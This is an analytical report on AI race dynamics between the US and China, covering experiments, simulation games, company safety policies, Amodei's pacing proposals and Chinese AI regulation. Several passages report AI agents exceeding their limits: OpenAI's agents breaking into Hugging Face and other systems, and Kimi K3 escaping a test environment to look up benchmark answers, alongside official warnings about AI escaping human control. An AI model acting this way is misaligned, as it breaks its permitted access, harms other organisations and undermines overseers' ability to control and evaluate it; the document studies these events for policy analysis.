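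There seems to be no sound experiment in which researchers mention China to a random half of respondents and then ask all of them about domestic safety rules. Such a study would be cheap and would test the effect of the race argument much more directly than anything above.

### Racing for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people to play an AI race game. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired each with a stranger. Both players ran companies competing for "technological supremacy", and in each round they simultaneously chose between Safe and Unsafe development.

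A Safe choice moved a player forward one step. An Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more in that round. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a player who won or tied could lose everything in a setback. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

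With a maximum of 60%, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect only 27. Players in that group still chose Unsafe about 56% of the time after the first round. The rate was also 56% with a maximum of 90%, where two players who always chose Unsafe could expect only 7 points each. It was 64% with a maximum of 10%, where two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones.

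Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that players more willing to gamble would choose Unsafe more often. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns and found that the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. If players really were responding to each other, one player's restraint should also make the other more restrained, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes that China would respond to American caution with its own.

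That pattern may be weaker than it looks, because some pairs could have been more reckless than others from the start. Fernández Domingos and Han allowed for this in another analysis. Among players who had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival then multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by only 1.3, compared with 1.9 in the main analysis. The smaller effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

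The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is even weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, players who were a step behind had about a third higher odds of choosing Unsafe. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis excluded players' first moves. But after choosing Unsafe, players were more likely to choose it again if they were ahead.

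Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much less risk people would have taken without one. Setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk. Losing £2 this way is very different from causing a catastrophe that also kills your rival. A shared danger might make players more cautious, or more inclined to leave caution to someone else.

### Intelligence Rising

Simulation games give players more options than Safe or Unsafe. In Intelligence Rising, which researchers at Oxford and Cambridge developed, four teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. On each turn they choose policies and divide their research effort between making AI more capable, making it safer and building applications. They can keep some of these choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

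*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, but five had 20 to 60. Those five were held at conferences of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about AI. Other groups came from universities, think tanks, insurers and AI companies. At least 39 games included people working in or training for AI development or governance.

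No team in any of these games delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost all of them. Company teams spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, then neglected it until the end or tried to get governments to pay for it. Many of these players knew the arguments about AI risk well, so ignorance can't explain their behaviour.

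Teams rarely agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly, and when they did, at least one team with significant research capacity usually cheated. Hasty negotiations near the end of the games mostly failed. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, which counts against the view that a large lead would make America safe.

The best outcomes came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several years and signed agreements with strict verification. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that a deal also had to guarantee the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments. That fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a rival with less to fear from losing has less reason to cut corners on safety. The Chinese teams found it easier to coordinate their companies and were usually more consistent about reducing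 risk, while American agreements often fell apart after a Republican won the presidency. But 21 of the games took place in Britain, so these patterns may reflect the players' views of American and Chinese politics more than how either country would behave.

The designers also built much of the race into the game. Each team has its own victory conditions, and companies race ahead unless governments act early. After a treaty, the facilitator may secretly ask each party whether it wants to cheat, which encourages cheating. The game also has a last turn, when a team can cheat without facing the retaliation that sustains restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's models. A real government couldn't count on escaping retaliation.

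The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the outcomes of players' actions and then wrote up the lessons. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games and otherwise relied on client reports and memory, which is probably why they report that cheating was "common" without counting it. Their finding that nobody delayed deployment is much clearer, and it shows that people who understand the danger will still race under rules that reward winning. Running the same game with a shared score would show how much of the racing comes from those rules.

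## Company conduct: what AI developers did under competitive pressure

In the simulation game Intelligence Rising, the teams playing AI companies talked a lot about safety and then neglected it. Real AI companies have a more mixed record. OpenAI rushed the testing of one model to launch it before a competitor's conference, while Anthropic has just delayed a model by at least six weeks to make it safer. In the best-documented cases, the companies were worried about American rivals.

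### Staff, compute and testing time

No leading developer seems to regularly publish how many people work on safety or what share of its compute and budget they get. The public numbers come mostly from promises, resignations and leaks, so they rarely show a trend.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a new team that would work on controlling AI more capable than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that the team never got the compute. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that about half of the company's roughly thirty people working on the risks of very advanced AI had left. OpenAI would have had a commercial motive to sell products even if China had no AI industry.

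Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic had already reassigned dozens of people from making its models more capable to working on safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others in late November. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, mentions seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. At that salary, 100 people cost $40 million a year, more than the $25 million Scott Alexander allowed for testing models. Anthropic probably loses far more from the work they stop doing, because they include several of its most senior capability leads. But without a company-wide total, outsiders can't tell what share of its researchers now work on safety.

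The evidence about testing time is better. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers of OpenAI's o3 model had less than a week. Its sources thought the tests had become less thorough, and it described OpenAI as racing against Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Both accounts could be true, since a company can automate the tests it already knows how to run and still have less time to discover new problems.

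The clearest case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives wanted to launch before Google's event, and that safety staff had nine days to do their work and worked twenty-hour shifts. The Journal's sources said a later analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal limit for persuasiveness. OpenAI told the Washington Post that it hadn't cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful. Because Google's choice of date had nothing to do with how dangerous GPT-4o was, it is unusually easy to attribute the hurry to competition, although the evidence is one launch and the memories of anonymous staff.

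The best example involving China is from January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. Altman called the new competition invigorating and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini four days later, but DeepSeek can't have sped up its release much, because Altman had announced ten days before his post that the model would come out in a couple of weeks. There is also no good public evidence that OpenAI tested o3-mini less because of DeepSeek.

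### Promises that depend on rivals

Several developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they require before going further. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made these requirements depend partly on what competitors do.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and announced that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to tell the public about the adjustment, and to check that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

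Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally went further than OpenAI's framework. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic said that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". TIME reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

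The table includes two earlier exceptions in Anthropic's policy.

| Policy | Rival whose conduct matters | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | "a clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" close to causing a global catastrophe | Loosen its limits in an emergency, after consulting governments |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | "another actor in the frontier AI ecosystem" without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards and press for American regulation |
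| OpenAI, April 2025 | "another frontier AI developer" without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements but stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Developers that carry on without strong protections | Continue training when it would once have paused |

None of these policies names China. Anthropic's 2023 policy comes closest with the phrase "rogue state", which the company dropped the following year. The later versions would apply equally to a careless developer in China or the United States.

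These exceptions make some sense, because if criminals can already use one company's model to build a weapon, a second model with the same ability adds less danger than the first did. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one determines how safe the others are. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival helps only a little, because a company can keep that promise by being slightly more careful than a very careless competitor.

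Anthropic also had a political reason for its change. It had hoped that governments would eventually require everyone to take similar precautions, and it complained that government policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. The race argument may have weakened this promise indirectly, by discouraging the federal rules that would have made it easier to keep.

### Amodei's pacing plan

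Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down less than seven months after the company gave up its promise to pause. He had previously campaigned for transparency laws and chip controls, but had conceded in an earlier essay that these were "not enough". Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that became necessary. People at competing companies evidently doubted that any one company could slow AI down alone.

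Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the kind of access employees have. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this step and has since begun working with such evaluators.

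Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and a limit on the pace of progress, with their governments' help. Third, those governments would try to coordinate with China, to the extent they could verify its compliance, while America kept its export controls. Amodei doesn't think the steps must happen strictly in that order.

He was reacting partly to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He thinks it would be a mistake to treat the attack as one company's failure, because milder incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

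The sequel of 30 November proposes a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. Under the speed limit, a company that trained a much more capable model couldn't use it to improve future models for 60 to 90 days (Slashdot, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws*). Government agencies could also block models that reached certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security.

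Anthropic has voluntarily adopted weaker versions of some of these measures. It postponed the main training run of its next models from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security and alignment work by then. It paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, which delayed some launches. It also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models.

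Anthropic's experiment is much milder than the law it wants. If a company trained a better model every three months, a 14-day wait would keep its newest model out of this research for about 15% of the time, a 60-day wait for about two thirds of the time, and a 90-day wait for nearly all of it. Research would slow by less than these percentages, because researchers could still use the previous model.

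The training delay looks like a bigger sacrifice. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since only a few months usually separate the leading American developers. Six weeks would be between about 15% and 46% of America's three-to-nine-month lead over China, but America doesn't lose that much when Anthropic waits and its American rivals carry on. The day before Amodei announced the delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

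Anthropic will also recover some of the lost time because it is continuing smaller experiments. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports an outside group's finding that Anthropic was already developing its AI twice as quickly as the year before. At that speed, it could stop work completely for six weeks and still make almost 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it used to.

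### Why Amodei wants to slow down but not stop

Amodei calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects enormous benefits from AI, and believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed that.

He fears that if China led, its AI projects might take the risks of losing control that American companies were trying to avoid. He also fears that if those projects kept control, they might dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead. Export controls fit this plan because they extend that lead and so allow a longer slowdown. Mowshowitz notes that the sequel also endorses three bills to tighten chip controls.

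In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sides with Trump against the plan. A slowdown that ends before China catches up would do little to help China, but people would need to know when to end it.

Bauschard thinks Amodei never explains what the lead is. A country might have the best model at mathematics while its rival has more AI in its factories, and either advantage could disappear with the next release. According to Bauschard, the gap that matters is one that lets a country do something specific to its rival, such as attack its weapons systems with software it can't detect or repair. The ambiguity makes Amodei's rule hard to apply, because a nine-month lead in models would allow a fairly long slowdown, a three-month lead would allow a short one, and there is no lead to use in the industries where China is ahead. Amodei seems to mean a lead in frontier models,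 but outsiders can't test the models that are kept private.

Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI might escape human control while assuming that China's AI would obey Beijing. This objection is less convincing, because Amodei says Chinese projects could also lose control of their AI. He claims only that they would be dangerous even if they kept control.

### Does the plan mainly help Anthropic?

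Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei wants governments to require the tests and audits that Anthropic already does. Karpf also says Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay going public. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, less than two weeks before the sequel appeared.

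Amodei partly concedes the point about self-interest, since he recommends coordinated pacing to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A limit on the pace of development that applied equally to every company would help the leading one stay ahead. But the same is true of any rule meant to stop companies from undercutting each other on safety, so it's a reason to let someone other than Anthropic write the details. The six-week delay is also hard to explain as a bid for advantage, unless Anthropic expects a reputation for caution to be worth more than the lost time.

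Karpf's doubts about embedded evaluators are stronger. Bank supervisors get their power from the law, but Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes, as the blogger SE Gyges points out in a passage Karpf quotes. An evaluator who works beside Anthropic's engineers for a fifth of their pay will probably end up applying for a job there, while one who is paid as much as they are will probably depend on money from Anthropic's investors. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at Enron. A law could fix much of this by guaranteeing evaluators' access and funding them with public money or a compulsory fee.

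Anthropic's lobbying has lagged behind Amodei's essays. A federal bill that Anthropic had drafted for congressional offices leaked in October. The company's head of federal affairs said the draft left out ideas like pacing partly because they were so new (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The bill would also have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Six weeks after the leak, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also opposed any weakening of companies' liability for the harm they cause.

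### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

In a voluntary accord, the companies agreed to monitor what their models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, and to keep the models from hacking other systems. Each company would have an internal team check that these controls work, hire an outside auditor to check them again, and have an independent board committee oversee everyone involved. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

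There were no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Commitment | First deadline |
|---|---|
| Controls on models during training and use | A timetable by 31 December and minimum internal standards by 31 January |
| An internal team to check the controls | In place by 31 December |
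| An outside auditor | Hired by 31 December, with no date for finishing the audit |
| An independent board committee | An "aim" to meet by 31 January |

None of these dates had passed when Stan's article appeared on 6 December, so it was too early to tell which companies had complied. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding, and a company that missed a deadline would apparently face only embarrassment.

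Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the question of who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but Karpf makes a similar objection. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. The accord also sets no limit on speed, which Gan's model suggests is the more important omission.

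### Racing to the top and to the bottom

Anthropic has always justified building dangerous technology partly by the good example it can set. Amodei calls this the "race to the top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market forces push others to adopt it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

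That is plausible, although it comes from the head of the company that benefits from the story. Public events fit it fairly well. OpenAI published its first safety framework three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. In September 2026 Anthropic invited evaluators in, and within three weeks its biggest competitors had agreed to outside audits. But governments were also pressing companies to act. Britain asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and the White House organised the accord after several signatories disclosed break-ins by their own models.

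Bad examples can spread in the same way. Anthropic's policy included an exception for when competitors are careless six months before OpenAI announced a similar one. Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic sets its good example while racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race. Amodei admits some of this tension. The race to the top works best for the company in front, and being in front speeds up the whole field.

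Anthropic's history shows how competition can weaken a company's restraint. It had an early version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. This kept Anthropic from starting a commercial race, but OpenAI started one by launching ChatGPT. Anthropic released Claude four months later, in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

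The record doesn't show how much competition has reduced safety work overall. In 2026 alone, AI began improving faster, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, staff at several laboratories called for a slowdown, Anthropic sold shares to the public and an election changed control of Congress. Any of these could have made a company more careful, and some could also have made it hurry. When Anthropic moves 100 people to safety work after these events, we can't tell which event led to the move, or how many more people it would have moved without competitors.

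The events of 2026 count against a simple version of the theory that pressure from China makes American companies careless. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight models came closer to the American frontier, yet Anthropic slowed down and the other signatories accepted audits. A frightening accident can apparently influence companies more than a narrowing lead does, at least for a few months.

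Researchers could learn more by studying surprises, as with GPT-4o and Google's conference. If they knew when each company started and finished testing each model, they could see whether tests became shorter after a competitor's unexpected release. Comparing the effects of Chinese and American releases would show which rivalry matters more. Companies don't usually publish testing dates, but the auditors they have promised to hire could record them.

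## Chinese conduct: what China's government and laboratories do about AI safety

Chinese AI developers compete with American companies and with one another, so they have similar reasons to hurry. The reciprocity premise of the race argument is the stronger claim that China would continue at full speed even if the United States held back. Nobody can test that directly, because the United States has barely held back. But we can look at what China already does about AI risk without an agreement and what its leaders and companies seem to want from AI.

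### What Chinese law requires

China's 2023 rules on generative AI are binding, and the tests that companies must pass before offering a model to the public are mostly about censorship. In 2024 a national committee issued a technical standard to go with the rules. It lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and infringing other people's rights. In the same standard, the committee asked developers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help someone make biological weapons, but it set no test for any of these dangers.

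The 2023 rules don't apply to a model that a company builds and uses without offering it to the Chinese public. That is a large gap for anyone worried about recursive self-improvement, because a dangerous system would probably appear first inside a laboratory.

Newer measures come closer to addressing catastrophic risk. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes AI-agent guidelines that China's internet regulator and other bodies issued jointly in May. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk. Developers are supposed to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by their agents, and users should keep the final say over agents' decisions. But an instruction to improve is hard to enforce, and Chinese standards allow outside safety assessments but do not give evaluators the place inside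 companies that Amodei proposes.

In October China also proposed export controls on hacking technology. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malware with AI and restrict exports of AI tools that find software vulnerabilities. If regulators treated publishing a model's weights as an export, the controls could limit what Chinese companies release, but they wouldn't stop those companies from building such tools for use in China.

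On 3 November China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the news site ifeng reported. Life-cycle standards could close the gap in the 2023 rules by covering training and internal use. But the State Council put a draft AI law on its legislative plan in 2023 and China still has no general AI law, so the promise of faster legislation means little until a text is published.

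### Official warnings about losing control

Chinese officials were writing about AI escaping human control well before American executives asked for a slowdown. The table draws on The Straits Times, on *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke's (2026) column about China's latest safety framework, and on an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. The three frameworks are voluntary.

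| Date | Text | Warning or instruction |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | First AI safety framework | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control |
| September 2025 | Second framework | This could follow a sudden "leap" in intelligence; developers should prevent loss of control |
| July 2026 | Speech by Xi Jinping | AI should "always remain under human control" |
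| By early October 2026 | Third framework | AI may show a "self-accelerating trend" |
| 16 November 2026 | *Qiushi* essay | Frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints |

The *Qiushi* essay goes furthest. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) writes that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The same post warns that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" can have a looser meaning, such as a burst of progress.

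An expert commentary on the internet regulator's website had already mentioned threats to human survival when explaining the second framework, so the idea was less new than its appearance in the journal. The editors evidently stood by the warning, because eleven days after the essay was published, the journal's website reprinted the section containing it as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026).

The warning is one sentence in a long essay that says much more about faked recordings of politicians, attacks on power grids, autonomous weapons and the lack of computing power in poor countries. Qing Yuan calls for faster safety research, so that risk control keeps pace with innovation, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down. Qing Yuan also recommends starting international cooperation with "low-sensitivity" subjects such as climate warnings and disease monitoring. That may be a sensible way to build trust,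 but it delays cooperation on the danger that Qing Yuan describes as the most alarming.

Beijing is probably less worried about losing control of AI than about people using it to tear society apart. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argues that Chinese leaders see the second danger as more immediate. China's binding rules fit this view, since they are much stricter about what a chatbot tells people than about what an agent might do by itself.

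### What the laboratories do

Chinese companies have made some of the same promises as American ones. In December 2024 seventeen of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary commitments to test their models for dangers and set up safety teams. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory helped publish a framework that sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, much like Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks.

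Chinese laboratories have weaker safety records than the best American companies, but similar records to some other American companies. In its December 2025 ratings, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Z.ai and DeepSeek a D, and Alibaba a D−. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also got a D, so a laboratory's country alone does not explain its grade.

American and British government testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. K3 was much less capable than the American models in the comparison. In 41 tasks involving flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, it never ran code of its own choosing, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 tasks on average. The testers had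 switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so the comparison measures ability, not how safe each product is for the public.

In August K3 got out of a British test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. OpenAI's agents had done something similar on a much larger scale a month earlier. Chinese developers evidently have the same trouble controlling their models as OpenAI does, so they have their own reason to work on the problem.

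Z.ai took an unusual precaution that month with its new model, GLM-5.3. It published scores showing how well the model could hack, then withheld the weights until vetted security partners had evaluated it for two weeks, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would make attacks much more common. The two-week delay was short, but longer than the nine days that OpenAI's safety staff reportedly had for GPT-4o.

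### Moonshot and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The best-documented safety decision by a Chinese laboratory came in October. Moonshot announced that it had removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and simulated training tasks, while keeping general coding skills. The company said it didn't want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

Moonshot measured the effect with its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

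| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model Moonshot released still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, and the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that K3.1 Pro is K3 with a lot of further training, so K3.1 Pro presumably kept whatever hacking knowledge K3 had, which may be one reason the cuts didn't remove more. General coding ability also helps a great deal with breaking into software.

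The cuts don't seem to have weakened Moonshot's K3.1 Pro much. It scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Comparing its score with the uncut version's would show the effect more exactly.

On 4 November the weights appeared on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page at Hugging Face. After that, Moonshot couldn't withdraw the model, and anyone with enough chips and the right data could retrain it in the skills that had been filtered out of its training data. Keeping the weights private would have been much safer than filtering the data. Britain's AI Security Institute says the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" (quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, 2026).

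The cuts kept Moonshot from publishing a model that beat DeepSeek's at hacking on this test, so its release added less to what criminals could already download. OpenAI and Anthropic used the same reasoning when they made their safeguards depend on their rivals'. It has the same weakness here, because if DeepSeek publishes a better hacking model, Moonshot can match it without breaking its stated aim.

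We can't be sure why Moonshot did it. The White House had accused the company in July of using banned Nvidia chips, K3's escape had attracted criticism, and China's draft controls on hacking technology came out about a week before the announcement. The draft came too late to explain the training, unless Moonshot knew about it in advance. Whatever the motive, a Chinese company in a close contest chose a lower score on a dangerous ability and said so publicly. This is good evidence that Chinese laboratories will take precautions that require little sacrifice, but not that they would slow down, since Moonshot was releasing its most capable model at the time.

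### What China is trying to build

Many people who study China describe its AI strategy as following the leader closely and putting AI to use everywhere. Sheehan told Thompson that the government's biggest recent AI policy is "AI+", meaning AI plus manufacturing, AI plus scientific research and so on. He said that Americans debating AI treat every development as a clue about when human-level AI will arrive, while China's political leaders don't. Some Chinese scientists, academics and journalists doubt even this more modest programme. In *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, Fu (2025) describes their worries about hype, lost jobs and badly coordinated deployment.

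The laboratories are more ambitious. The main evidence is a record of a meeting that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, held with investors in May 2026. Huxiu published a version, *梁文锋投资者交流会* (虎嗅网, 2026), warning that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it, and that software had transcribed the recording and AI had edited the transcript. But Li and Wen (李 and 温, 2026) report in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* that an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed the record was genuine. Individual words may be wrong, but the main points are probably right.

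Liang said DeepSeek was pursuing only AGI, and that products for consumers and businesses were by-products. The stages he described amount to a plan for recursive self-improvement. Models first learned to reason step by step, then to work as agents, and must next learn continually, as people do. After that he expects a "singularity" in which a model can develop its own successor, and only then capable robots. Phoenix's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that he thinks this will be gradual, and that he wants DeepSeek's next model to be useful first to DeepSeek's own developers, because that is the fastest way to AGI.

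The plan is also short of chips. Liang put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the Americans, with about a twentieth of their compute, according to another Phoenix report, *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (凤凰网, 2026). He spoke often of "restraint", but he meant giving up profits and side projects to improve the odds of reaching AGI, not holding back for safety. He also said DeepSeek would publish even its strongest model. If it kept that promise after reaching his singularity, anyone with enough chips could run a model able to build better models, which could matter more for safety than whether DeepSeek gets there first.

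People at other Chinese companies have expressed views similar to Liang's. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in human-level AI but not yet in AI far beyond it. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect progress through robots and the physical world rather than through sudden, explosive gains in software.

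So "fast follower" describes the government's priorities better than the laboratories' goals. The laboratories may be following mainly because they lack chips. Americans who assume that China has no interest in AGI are therefore probably too relaxed. But there is little public evidence for the view that China has a single national project racing to superintelligence.

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see Americans as dealing with the hard problems of alignment and security, and expect to piggyback on the results. If he is right, American safety research makes Chinese AI safer too, even if China never reciprocates. But if American companies neglected the work because China wasn't doing it, perhaps nobody would do it.

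### How Chinese commentators read the calls to slow down

Some of the experts who told the Global Times that American slowdown proposals serve to contain China also think the proposals are insincere. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, said that "no company will actually slow down" and that each wants the others to slow down while it keeps running. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, said Americans assume that other countries will do to them what they would do to others.

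The charge of containment is partly true, because Amodei's plan depends on export controls that would keep the United States ahead of China. Ma was wrong about the companies, though, because Anthropic postponed its main training run two months later.

Chinese officials' reactions seem to depend on how Americans make the case for slowing AI. Zhuang and Sheehan point out that Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than a thousand AI employees all said in June and July that safety might require slowing down. Chinese media covered these statements, but the government made no official comment. It did respond harshly to Amodei's September essay, which also attacked the Communist Party. That essay was more detailed and got far more attention than the earlier statements, but the comparison suggests that officials object more to containing China than to slowing AI.

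Zhuang and Sheehan report that, in private, some influential people in Chinese AI policy are increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one response. Chinese sceptics mostly question Amodei's motives or whether pacing would work. Many American sceptics raise the same doubts, and each side's doubts rest partly on the belief that the other will cheat. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that belief alone can keep a race going.

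### Whether American behaviour changes Chinese policy

The best general account, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), finds that Chinese policy has swung between control and growth since 2017. It finds that China's leaders loosen the rules when they think the country's technology is behind or its economy is weak, and tighten them when they feel confident.

China weakened its 2023 AI rules between the April draft and the final version in July. The draft required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate, and the journalist Ezra Klein, quoted in Nonzero, found it "much more restrictive" than anything America or Europe had in mind. The final version only asked companies to take steps to improve the data. By then, ChatGPT was far ahead of its Chinese rivals and the Chinese economy was struggling. Many Chinese companies and scholars had also criticised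 the draft, so America's lead was at most one cause of the change.

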